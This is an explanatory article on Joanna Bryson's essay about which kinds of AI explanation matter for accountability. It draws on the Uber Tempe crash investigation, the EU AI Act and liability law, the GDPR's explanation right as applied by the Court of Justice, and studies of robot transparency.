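# Joanna Bryson's "Six Kinds of Explanation for AI (One Is Useless)"

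## What the essay says and why Bryson wrote it

*Six kinds of explanation for AI (one is useless)* is a short essay that the computer scientist Joanna Bryson published on her blog in September 2019. It discusses what people should ask for when they want an explanation of an AI system, such as one that turns down loan applications or steers a car. Bryson thinks they should first ask for records of what people did: who built the system, how they built it, and how it came onto the market. Next, they should ask for evidence of how the system's inputs led to its outputs. She would let the company selling the system decide whether it should also have inner workings that a person can read, provided the law holds that company liable for what the system does. The useless kind of explanation is an account of what every number inside a neural network does, which she thinks nobody needs.

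Bryson has a doctorate in computer science from MIT and earlier degrees in psychology and artificial intelligence. She was a Reader (roughly an associate professor) at the University of Bath when she wrote the essay. Since February 2020 she has been Professor of Ethics and Technology at the Hertie School in Berlin.

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output by computing many small sums. Each unit in the network takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes the total to other units, usually after a simple adjustment such as replacing a negative total with zero. In a toy network for loans, one unit might compute 0.8 times the applicant's income minus 1.2 times the applicant's debts, so its weights are 0.8 and −1.2. The weights are learned in training rather than chosen by a programmer. They typically start out random, and a procedure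 repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the right answers and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The networks that *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* describes have millions or even billions of these weights, which produce the output jointly, so looking at any one of them reveals very little. A "deep" neural network has several layers of units between input and output.

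### The panel in Tallinn

The essay grew out of an argument at the Tallinn Digital Summit, an annual meeting in Estonia that brought ministers and technologists together on 17 September 2019 to discuss AI in government. The Baltic Course's *Estonia* (2019), a news report from that day, lists Bryson among the speakers, along with Steve Hsu, a physicist and senior vice president for research at Michigan State University, and Nanjira Sambuli, a Kenyan researcher at the World Wide Web Foundation. Tallinn Digital Summit's *Top AI experts give a public lecture at TalTech* (2019) announced that the three would also give a joint public lecture on 16 September.

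The argument took place on a panel of Hsu, Sambuli and the designer Ben Cerveny. As Bryson tells it, Hsu began by saying that explanation was impossible for AI. Sambuli and Cerveny pushed back, apparently to his surprise, and he agreed with them at once, but then made the narrower claim that "deep explanation" was still impossible. Nobody knows what every weight in a deep neural network does, so nobody can get the kind of explanation from it that a set of written rules would give.

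This account comes from only one side. I have not found Hsu's own account or a recording of the panel, although the Tallinn Digital Summit's organisers announced in *TDS2019 aftermovie, sessions & plenaries now available on YouTube* that they had put videos of all the panels online.

Bryson also says that Hsu's opening move looked to her very much like an attempt at the organised disinformation that Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway document in *Merchants of Doubt*, their book on how a small group of scientists helped industries keep alive doubts about the harm of tobacco and the reality of global warming. She adds that Microsoft, "or at least its engineers", used to obstruct the regulation of AI with similar talk but had stopped two years earlier. She offers no evidence for either charge beyond her own impression, and says she does not know whether the Microsoft engineers were acting together.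 Her argument doesn't depend on either charge, because motives don't affect whether an account of every weight would be useful.

Bryson does not dispute the claim that nobody knows what each weight does. She replies "So what?" and argues that the claim is irrelevant, first in a tweet comparing the concern to worrying about a table's molecules when setting down a plate, and then in the essay.

Most of the essay's content predates the panel. In January 2019, two officials wanted a one-page summary, and Bryson responded in *A smart bureaucrat's guide to AI regulation* by listing the records that AI developers should keep. By July, her chapter for an Oxford handbook, *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bryson, 2019), had covered records of development, logs of operation, tests on opaque systems, simpler models of complex ones, and systems that readily produce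 explanations themselves. She also writes there that many respected AI professionals had claimed a right to explanation would rule out advanced machine learning, because such systems are too complex for anyone to know their exact workings. She admits in a footnote that she had heard this claim in high-level policy meetings but could not find it in print. If Bryson's report is right, Hsu gave her a public example of a position she had been arguing against for some time, and a name for it.

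### Five useful kinds and a sixth

Bryson sorts the useful explanations into three broad categories and splits two of them in half, which makes five kinds. The sixth, useless kind is not part of her numbering. She mostly numbers the kinds rather than naming them, so the short names in the table are for convenience.

| Kind | What it explains | Her recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Development records | The human actions that led to the system's release, sale or operation | Mandatory, at a minimum, for commercial AI; other commercial software should have them too |
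| 2.1. Input testing | Which changes to the inputs change the output | Probably for all AI that interacts with people who did not build it |
| 2.2. Runtime log | What a working system received and what it decided | Probably for all AI that affects decisions about people who did not build it |
| 3.1. Readable representation | How the system works, through parts a person can read, such as rules or decision trees | The vendor's choice |
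| 3.2. Simpler model | Roughly how an opaque system works, through a more transparent model fitted to it | The vendor's choice |
| Sixth. Deep explanation | What every weight in a deep neural network does | Useless |

Bryson's demands become less firm as the list goes on. She uses the word "mandatory" only for development records, and writes "probably" for input testing and runtime logs. Her recap at the end of the essay is looser than the list, saying that *most* commercially released AI should allow this sort of checking, through input testing, logging, or both. Somebody drafting a rule from the essay would have to decide which version to follow. A lender that lets outsiders test its system but keeps no log of its decisions seems to satisfy the recap, but would probably fall short of the list.

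Bryson notes that many people want readable representations above all, and that some believe the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, already requires them. She disagrees, arguing that seeing exactly how a system works is not necessarily more useful than the first two categories. She doubts that transparency and performance really conflict, but she would let vendors weigh one against the other as long as the law holds them responsible for what their systems do. A company that is liable for its system's mistakes has its own reasons to want a system it can understand and repair. Where liability is weak, or where a harmed person has no practical way to bring a claim, that incentive disappears, and the essay gives no other reason for leaving the choice to the vendor.

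Bryson treats the different kinds of explanation as compatible. She writes that more sources of knowledge generally make understanding more likely, but that too much information is useless. She therefore objects to the sixth kind, an inventory of weights, which describes the system at the wrong level of detail for regulating or even programming it.

### When an explanation is enough

An explanation can only be useful or useless for some purpose. Bryson stated the purpose she had in mind in another blog post, a set of definitions meant to help people interpret the AI principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The principles are not legally binding, but 42 governments signed up to them at the start.

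Bryson defines responsibility as a property that a society assigns to individuals for what they do, and for what they fail to do when others expected them to act. Societies differ over whom they hold responsible. A family may hold a child or a dog responsible for knowing where to pee, while a government holds only legal persons responsible. Accountability is the capacity to assign responsibility to the right person or organisation. Transparency is the property of a system that makes it possible to trace accountability, and an explanation is one form of transparency.

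From these definitions, Bryson argues that people have enough of an explanation when they can assign accountability. Suppose a lender's system turns down nearly everyone from one district, and the lender's records show that an engineer warned of a gap in the training data but a manager released the system anyway. Those records are enough, even if nobody has looked at the system's weights, because a court can tell from them whose decision to examine. A complete account of the weights alone would not be enough, because it wouldn't identify who was responsible.

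The test works only where people already agree on what engineers and managers should have done. Bryson relies on "some combination of expertise and precedent" for that agreement, and there may be little of either for a new technology. The test also serves the court better than the applicant, who may care less about whom to blame than about whether the refusal was justified. A reader raised a similar point in a comment under the essay, writing that people are often unaware of the true reasons for their own decisions. The reader suggested that perhaps the operators of AI systems should therefore owe others a justification, which anyone could challenge, rather than an explanation of the reasoning. Below the comment, Bryson posted only a pointer to her handbook chapter. In the chapter she allows for other kinds of transparency, such as those that help users defend their interests or developers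 find faults, but she writes that from a legal perspective transparency has one goal, which is to make sure the right people are blamed.

Bryson has kept to this view. In her May 2026 keynote at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents in Cyprus, *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, she defined accountability as a society's capacity to trace responsibility and transparency as the way to implement it, adding "Not an end in itself." By then the systems under discussion were quite different. In the talk's printed abstract, Bryson (2026) describes people who have experience building AI agents gaping in horror as ordinary users give their passwords and credit cards to systems that no one has validated. Her slides treat AI as the output of corporations, which often use it to blur accountability, though she does not think this is inevitable.

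### Why the explanation has to lead to people

Bryson puts development records first because humans are "the only beings our law can hold accountable". Her whole ranking depends on this premise, which she defends with a claim about AI and a claim about law.

Bryson argues that somebody always makes AI, and her first publication on AI ethics, in 1998, was titled "Just Another Artifact". She says this is also true of machine learning, because automating part of a design process does not remove the designers, even though no programmer writes the weights. People chose the learning algorithm and the data, and they decided when the system had trained enough for release, what test would show it, and whether to keep testing afterwards. They could have documented each of these decisions, so an organisation that says "the machine learned it" has left out the decisions it can answer for.

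Bryson claims that law exists mainly to deter. In her guide for officials, she writes that many people think of justice as compensation, but that not every wrong can be put right, so the penalties for wrongs that courts do deal with have to be disproportionately heavy. In a hypothetical case, a company gains €1 million from a careless release, and courts trace one in ten such releases to the company responsible. A €1 million fine would then cost the company €100,000 on average, so carelessness would still be profitable. The fine would have to exceed €10 million to deter it. Better records help courts trace more releases, and if they could trace half, a fine just above €2 million would be enough.

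Threats of punishment don't work on a machine, in Bryson's view. A programmer can easily write a program that says "Don't put me in jail!", but cannot program the dread of losing status and years of life that makes jail a threat to most humans. She imagines a robot fitted with a camera, a timer and a bomb that goes off if the camera sees nobody for ten minutes. The bomb might not change the robot's behaviour at all, although someone reasoning by empathy might think the robot has a stronger motive to avoid solitude than any person has. Even a robot that could detect its situation and revise its plans would feel no fear.

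This is perhaps the weaker half of the case. A robot that changes its plans to avoid a penalty is responding to the penalty, and a legislator who wants to prevent harm may not care whether the robot feels fear. Bryson's other argument does not depend on what machines feel. She observes that the law already treats corporations as persons, but that this works only to the extent that the real people in control suffer when the corporation does wrong. A corporation set up so that they do not suffer is a shell company, and an AI system that bore its own legal liability would be "the ultimate shell company". Its owners could shift blame onto it even if it dreaded punishment. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017) had reached a similar conclusion in a law journal article, *Of, For, and By the People*, arguing that the difficulty of holding "electronic persons" accountable outweighs the "highly precarious"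 moral interests that legal personhood for AI might protect.

Bryson writes that no fact of biology or computer science determines where human responsibility should end. Societies have to choose that point, and she wants them to choose one that keeps makers and operators answerable. Her argument does not depend on machines being unintelligent. In the 2026 slides, she sorts possible bearers of legal rights and obligations by whether they can know and carry out the law and whether they are unique and vulnerable. Most humans and many corporations meet both conditions. "Intelligent law systems" meet only the first, and she lists them in the same box as shell companies.

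## Keeping records of what people and systems did

If responsibility must ultimately rest with people, somebody needs to record what those people do as they do it. Bryson's January 2019 guide for officials lists what an AI developer should record. Programmers already do some of this with version-control tools, which store every change to a program along with its author, the time and usually a short note on the reason.

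The guide lists the records but mostly doesn't explain how to use them. In the earlier example of a lender whose system turns down nearly everyone from one district, each record could help answer a different question about the refusals.

| Record | What it should contain | Question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes | Who changed which line, when and why | Did someone alter the program shortly before the refusals began? |
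| Software libraries | Which ready-made components the developers used, and their origin | Did the fault come in with a component that another company wrote? |
| Data sources | Which datasets the system learned from, and their origin | Did the data include enough borrowers from the district? |
| Training procedures | Who did what, when and why | Did someone remove or relabel the district's records before training? |
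| Training parameters | Who changed which setting, when and why | Did someone make the system more cautious about unfamiliar applicants? |
| Tests | How the developers chose and ran them, and the results | Did anyone compare refusal rates between districts, and who saw the result? |

Training parameters, unlike weights, are settings that people choose, such as how many times training runs through the data.

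Bryson asks for the reason behind most of these actions, and reasons are the hardest thing to recover later. A note an engineer wrote at the time is better evidence than a manager's explanation in court, because nobody knew then that there would be a failure to explain. Such notes also help careful developers demonstrate due diligence, the care they took to prevent harm, which Bryson wants producers to be able to do. She also wants some testing to continue after release. A lender's applicants in a recession, for example, may differ from the people in its training data, so a system that tested well at launch may later do worse.

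### What a working system should log

A runtime log continues the record once the system is in use. In her guide, Bryson asks for a record of what the acting system perceives, what it does and why. For a loan system, a useful entry would hold the applicant's data, the resulting score, the decision, the time and the software version, which an investigator would need to match the decision to the development records. The "why" is harder to record, because intermediate results that are easy to log, such as a risk score, may not explain how the system arrived at them.

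Bryson insists that logs be secure because people have to be able to trust them. After an accident, a company that holds the only copy has a motive to edit it, and an intruder who can change the system may be able to hide the change. A common safeguard is to store with each entry a short code computed from that entry and the previous code. Anyone who edits an old entry then has to recompute all the later codes, and an outsider who kept a copy of the latest code will notice that it no longer matches.

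How long to keep a log depends on who is in it. A robot moving through a city records passers-by who never agreed to deal with it, so Bryson wants the robot to overwrite old data regularly. A crash is usually obvious at once, so someone can save the relevant part of the log. She thinks logs for loans or taxes might be worth keeping for some years. She does not explain why, but a refused applicant may complain months later, and a pattern of unfair refusals may become visible only after thousands of decisions.

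### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The automated system was driving, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash largely from the car's data. The car had radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software sorted each object it detected into a class (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other") and predicted the object's path from that class and its earlier positions. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes what the system recorded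 about Herzberg.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and moving along the next lane |
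| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, too late to steer around; the system holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the system sounds an alert and starts a gradual slowdown |
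| 0.02 | 39.0 | None recorded | The operator takes the wheel |

The car slowed slightly before the last second because the system had already planned a right turn. The system had tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds without detecting that she was walking across the road. Whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object.

The table does not explain why the software worked this way, so the NTSB also needed to know what Uber had decided. Uber had not designed the system to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk, although it trained its operators to look out for them and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. It had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The car covered about 60 feet during that second. Even after the delay, the software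 would brake hard only if that could prevent a collision, not if it could only make one less severe.

Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the automated system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors, and its system avoided her in 17 of them. In the other three, it cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to run both systems together, so the problem had been solvable.

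Other records showed that the operator's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and an inward-facing camera recorded her looking down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. She told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the tablet that displayed system information, but the tablet's log showed no such interaction. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Its supervisors could have checked the camera footage for phone use, but they rarely did.

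Volvo's standard modules stored only 8 to 15 seconds around the impact, whereas Uber's equipment recorded the whole trip. The shorter recording would have intruded less on passers-by, but it could not have shown that the operator had been looking away throughout the drive.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. It reached these findings without explaining the system's weights or why the lidar software mistook a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle. It regarded such errors as normal in a system under development, and criticised Uber for having too few safeguards to catch them.

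Bryson wants much of this from records, because it leads back to people and their decisions. But the NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars anyone from using its accident reports as evidence in a civil suit for damages. Lawyers for a victim's family would have to build their case from the underlying evidence.

### Did the world know within a week?

Bryson's guide presents the car industry as an example of good practice. She claims that after every fatal accident involving an autonomous car, the entire planet has known within a week exactly what the car saw, how it processed this, and why it was set up to do so. The dates of the Tempe case do not support this claim.

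Police released video from the car three days after the crash. *Video of Fatal Self-Driving Car Accident Shows Pedestrian's Final Moments* (Kopytoff, 2018) reported that it appeared to show the car hitting Herzberg without slowing or swerving, and the operator looking down until the last moments. The video was a poor guide to what the car had detected, because Herzberg appears in the forward-facing footage only about two seconds before the impact, whereas the radar detected her 5.6 seconds before. The footage also made the street look darker than it did to NTSB investigators who visited at the same time of night.

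The first official account of the system's data was the NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, released on 24 May, 67 days after the crash, according to Fortune's *Uber Self-Driving Car Saw Pedestrian But Still Didn't Stop in Fatal Crash* (2018). It described the system's changing classifications and the lack of emergency braking. It also stated that the system was not designed to alert the operator, whereas the final report describes an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. Its only information about the operator's phones was her statement that neither was in use. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Three Takeaways from NTSB's Preliminary Report* (2018) noted that the report left many questions unanswered.

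Within a week of the crash, the public had seen what a dashboard camera recorded, but it did not know how the software had processed its sensor data, or why. The press did not report one of the most important design failures, the lack of any provision for jaywalkers, until 6 November 2019 (Fortune, 2019), almost 20 months after the crash and ten months after Bryson wrote her guide. The NTSB adopted its final report on 19 November.

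Bryson's reason for the supposed speed, that the car industry is already well regulated, does not fit the case well either. The federal road safety agency had set no safety standards for automated driving systems, and its guidance, which mentioned data recording, was voluntary. Uber had plenty of data because it was developing a system. The public eventually got an explanation because a federal agency spent 20 months on the case, and few people who are refused a loan will get that kind of investigation.

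### What a process audit asks

A process audit examines procedures whether or not an accident has happened. In her 2025 keynote at GOTO Copenhagen, a software conference, Bryson said that these auditors ask whether a company followed best practices, what tests it ran, and how it knew something was ready for release, according to InfoQ's *Accountability is the Goal for AI, with EU Regulations Supporting Transparency* (May 2026). She summed up the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, as a demand for "decent DevOps", meaning sound routines for building, releasing and running software. In a separate interview with InfoQ, she said that liability ultimately lies with the whole company, not with individual programmers.

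An auditor asking these questions at Uber before the crash could have learned a lot. The testing division had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. It said that managers spot-checked the operators' videos, but it kept records only when they found a violation, so it could not document how often they checked. Between April 2017 and February 2018, video reviews caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. That number might be reassuring if managers had made 2,000 checks, but it would be alarming if they had made 30.

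An auditor who read only Uber's written policies would have formed a better impression of the company. Uber banned phones, had a drug-testing policy and trained its operators for at least three weeks. Yet it never gave the operator in the Tempe crash a drug test, even after the crash, when its own policy required one. Her file held no reprimands, and she had earned a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017. Even if a company doesn't write such documents for show, they can mislead if nobody compares them with what its staff do.

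Outsiders also had little chance to review Uber's testing. Arizona did not require Uber to apply for permission to test with an operator on board, and the federal government's safety self-assessments were voluntary for companies. Uber published its first one in November 2018, more than seven months after Herzberg's death.

Even complete and honest records would not have made the car safe. Its system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and it withheld hard braking in the final seconds, as Uber had designed it to. An auditor therefore needs evidence of what the system does as well as evidence that people followed the procedure. After the crash, the British organisation Thatcham Research supplied some of this evidence with a test that could have been run beforehand. It drove the same model of Volvo, with its standard emergency braking on, towards a moving dummy with a bicycle.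 The car either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it.

### What EU law will require, and when

The AI Act requires much of what Bryson recommends, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess creditworthiness. Cars are largely exempt because separate EU vehicle-approval law governs them.

Companies that develop high-risk systems must keep technical documentation up to date throughout each system's life. According to the European Commission's *Recital 71*, this documentation should cover the system's capabilities and limitations, its algorithms and data, the processes for training, testing and validating it, and its risk management. Annex IV of the Act also requires test reports dated and signed by the responsible people, which is very close to Bryson's idea of a record that leads to a person. Article 17 requires companies to have a quality management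 system that includes written policies and procedures for matters such as design, testing and data, and sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff.

High-risk systems must also be able to log events automatically. Article 12, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires logging of events that help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. This general requirement is narrower than Bryson's request because it does not include a reason for each decision. The Act is stricter about storage than Bryson is for robots. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 18 requires them to keep the technical documentation for ten years.

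None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them that July. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses whose rules now start on 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028.

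Lawmakers gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act, so it could learn from the standards what records to keep in practice. According to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The quality management standard came out in October 2026, with the rest still in development.

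Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the Omnibus changes more cosmetic than real and argued that Brussels had only given itself more time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Someone who shares Bryson's priorities would worry instead that the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their developers later change the design significantly. A lender's system released during the extra 16 months may therefore never need these records under the Act.

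### Are vendors liable?

Bryson would let vendors decide how readable to make their systems, as long as the law holds them accountable for the results. In the EU, whether the law does this depends heavily on the kind of harm.

The law on physical harm is about to become much stricter. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

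Records matter under this directive because Article 9 lets a court order a company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must take account of trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume under Article 10 that the product was defective, though the company may try to prove otherwise. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

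A company might benefit from keeping no records, since it cannot disclose what it does not have, but the directive partly closes this gap. Courts must also presume a defect when a product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, and the preamble includes products that lack a legally required logging function. For high-risk AI, however, the AI Act's logging duty does not start until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, a claimant would need to rely on a logging duty in another law.

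A company that builds another firm's AI into its product is still responsible to its customers if that AI causes harm. Bryson told InfoQ that such a company needs contracts that let it recover damages from the supplier. She compared it to a carmaker, which is responsible to its customers for a supplier's faulty part and may not recover the money if the supplier is insolvent. The company therefore has good reason to ask for its suppliers' records before anything goes wrong.

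The directive gives the refused loan applicant much less help. It covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not a refusal that only causes financial loss or discriminates against someone. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped with fault-based claims by letting courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

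Loan applicants can still use data protection law, discrimination law or national negligence rules. But without the proposed directive, no common EU rule helps them obtain a lender's AI records in a negligence claim. Bryson's case for letting vendors decide whether to make their systems readable is therefore much stronger for machines that injure people than for systems that reject loan applications.

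## Testing inputs and building models people can read

A loan applicant who cannot get the lender's records may still learn something from the system if they can submit altered applications and see the results. This input testing requires no access to the system's inner workings.

The following lender is invented. It scores applicants with this formula, in which income and debt are in thousands of euros, and approves anyone who scores at least 20:

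score = 0.4 × income + 2 × years in current job − 0.6 × debt

The lender refuses a loan to an applicant who earns €40,000, has two years in the job and owes €5,000. A tester who doesn't know the formula resubmits the application with various changes.

| Change | Score (hidden from the tester) | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 + 4 − 3 = 17 | Refused |
| Income of €47,500 | 19 + 4 − 3 = 20 | Approved |
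| No debt | 16 + 4 − 0 = 20 | Approved |
| Three and a half years in the job | 16 + 7 − 3 = 20 | Approved |
| Income of €43,750 and debt of €2,500 | 17.5 + 4 − 1.5 = 20 | Approved |
| Ten centimetres taller | 16 + 4 − 3 = 17 | Refused |

The last row follows Bryson, whose own example is checking whether someone would have got a loan if they had been a little taller or younger.

Researchers call a result like "approved with no debt" a counterfactual explanation. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026), which adapts the technique to systems that generate content, describes the aim as finding minimal changes to an input that would lead to a different decision. Which change is smallest depends on the measure. Clearing the €5,000 debt is a smaller change in euros than the €7,500 pay rise, but the pay rise is smaller in percentage terms, at 19% against 100%.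 Neither measure shows which change the applicant could actually make, and a lender that reports only one has some freedom to choose the one that suits it.

### What input testing misses

Suppose the lender also takes 4 points off everyone who lives in one district. An applicant there with two years in the job and €5,000 of debt now needs an income of €57,500, while the same person living elsewhere would need €47,500. A tester who varies the income, job and debt but always enters an address in that district will find the €57,500 threshold and may conclude that the lender is strict. To find the penalty, the tester has to submit the same application with one address inside the district and one outside it.

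Even that can fail if the tester can see only the system's decisions. An applicant who would score 30 without the penalty gets the loan in either district, and one who would score 10 gets it in neither. Only applicants who would score at least 20 but less than 24 without the penalty get different decisions in the two districts, so the tester has to start from a borderline case.

Testing every combination of inputs is rarely possible. A system with 30 yes-or-no inputs has 2³⁰ combinations, or 1,073,741,824. At 1,000 tests a second, testing them all would take more than 12 days, and with 40 inputs it would take almost 35 years. Changing one input at a time takes only 30 tests after the first, and changing every pair takes another 435. But those tests could still miss a penalty that applies only when three inputs change together.

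A tester therefore does much better with a suspicion to follow. It might come from a runtime log showing that refusals cluster in one district, or from development records showing that someone added the address late in the project. Bryson's view that the kinds of explanation support each other holds up well here. Input testing also reveals only what the lender's system does, so the lender's reasons for penalising a district would have to come from its records or staff.

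### What a refused applicant has a right to know

Most applicants cannot run such tests themselves, so they depend on what the lender must tell them. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a system, without human involvement, makes decisions that significantly affect them. Scholars long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that some argued in 2017 that it did not, because the relevant articles covered only a system's general logic. The phrase about explaining "the decision reached" appears only in the law's preamble, which is not binding. Selbst and Powles replied that the GDPR's rights, taken together, required explanation in practice.

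The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), ruled in favor of a right to an explanation in February 2025. The case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, began when a mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet later gave CK information suggesting that her credit was very good, and its only explanation was that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

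An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK should receive much more, including:

- the personal data that went into the score;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value that the company assigned to her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

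The CJEU ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", concisely and in plain language, so that CK could understand which of her data it had used. It held that a complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. If the Vienna court established that the good result the company reported to CK differed from the assessment that led to the refusal, the company also had to explain why.

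The CJEU wrote that the Vienna court "could" find a credit-profiling explanation sufficiently transparent and intelligible if it showed how changed data would have changed the result, but left the decision to that court. The invented lender might therefore satisfy the law by telling the first applicant that an income of €47,500, or no debt, would have led to approval. It should not be enough to tell the applicant in the penalised district only that an income of €57,500 would have led to approval. That would be true, but the applicant would not learn that the lender had used the address.

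A company that wants to withhold details as a trade secret must still show them to a data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. Austria's rule, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, was incompatible with the GDPR. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary on the ruling, describes this as a first step, because consumers still cannot directly demand to know how much weight an agency gives each piece of data.

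Bryson's essay makes no legal argument about whether the GDPR requires readable representations. The ruling mostly supports her. It regulates the explanation a company gives, not the kind of system it builds, and a formula may not be an adequate explanation even if an expert could read it. But the ruling also narrows the choice that Bryson would leave to vendors. A lender may use an opaque system for fully automated decisions only if it can find out how the system used applicants' data and tell them.

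Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision is not fully automated. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of most kinds of listed high-risk systems, including credit scoring. This seems to include a bank employee who reads a score and then refuses the loan. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide this right, so it mainly fills gaps left by the GDPR. It does not require a readable representation either.

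### Systems built from readable parts

The invented lender's formula is a representation people can read. If it contained the term "− 4 if the applicant lives in district 7", anyone allowed to read it would quickly find the penalty, without guessing which input to vary.

Bryson warns that such systems can be too large to understand. She compares them to orchestral scores, since very few people can read a score and know exactly how the music will sound. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of questions, can quickly become too large. A full tree that asks ten yes-or-no questions in a row has 1,024 possible endings, and one that asks 20 has more than a million. An applicant could still follow the 20 answers that led to one refusal, but an auditor checking how the tree treats a whole district would have to consider a vast number of paths, and might go back to testing inputs.

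In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) tested whether seeing a readable system at work improves people's understanding of it. They used a small tracked robot that searched an area for people. Its plan had six goals in order of priority, such as avoiding obstacles or checking whether a source of heat was a human. Half of the participants also saw a live diagram of the plan that lit up the active parts. All participants then described in their own words what the robot was doing and why, and a researcher who did not know which group each person was in marked the answers.

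| | Online video | Robot seen in person |
|---|---|---|
| Participants without / with the diagram | 22 / 23 | 28 / 27 |
| Average accuracy of their descriptions | 1.86 / 3.39 | 1.89 / 3.52 |
| Felt they understood the robot's objective | 68% / 74% | 50% / 89% |
| Thought the robot was "thinking" | 36% / 65% | 46% / 56% |

The diagram produced a large and statistically significant improvement in accuracy in both experiments. Even so, the average participant who had the diagram scored far below the maximum, which was 6 in the online experiment. Some people with science or engineering degrees badly misunderstood what the robot was doing even with the diagram. One wondered whether the robot was making a 3D map and might then throw something into a bucket.

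The experiments are limited evidence for readable systems in general. In the second one, at a science centre in Bristol, the researchers switched the diagram on and off for periods of the day instead of assigning visitors at random. The visitors who saw it were on average eight years younger, and more of them had science or engineering degrees. The plan was also tiny, with only six goals, and the researchers compared a readable system with and without a display. They did not test it against an opaque system.

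The online participants who saw the diagram were more likely to think that the robot was thinking, which surprised the researchers, who had expected transparency to make it seem less human. The difference was not significant among those who saw the robot in person. A later pilot study by Mellmann, Arbuzova, Kontogiorgos and colleagues (2024), *Effects of Transparency in Humanoid Robots*, tested transparency with Pepper, a humanlike robot. It found, preliminarily, that people may attribute more agency to a robot that displays its goals. In her 2026 slides, Bryson emphasises that participants in the pilot also understood the robot better, thought it less autonomous and had a greater sense of human control. These findings can be compatible because she uses "agency" for a robot's ability to sense, act and remember, and "autonomy" for its having priorities of its own. The results she emphasises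 would be more encouraging for someone trying to keep responsibility with people, but a pilot cannot establish them.

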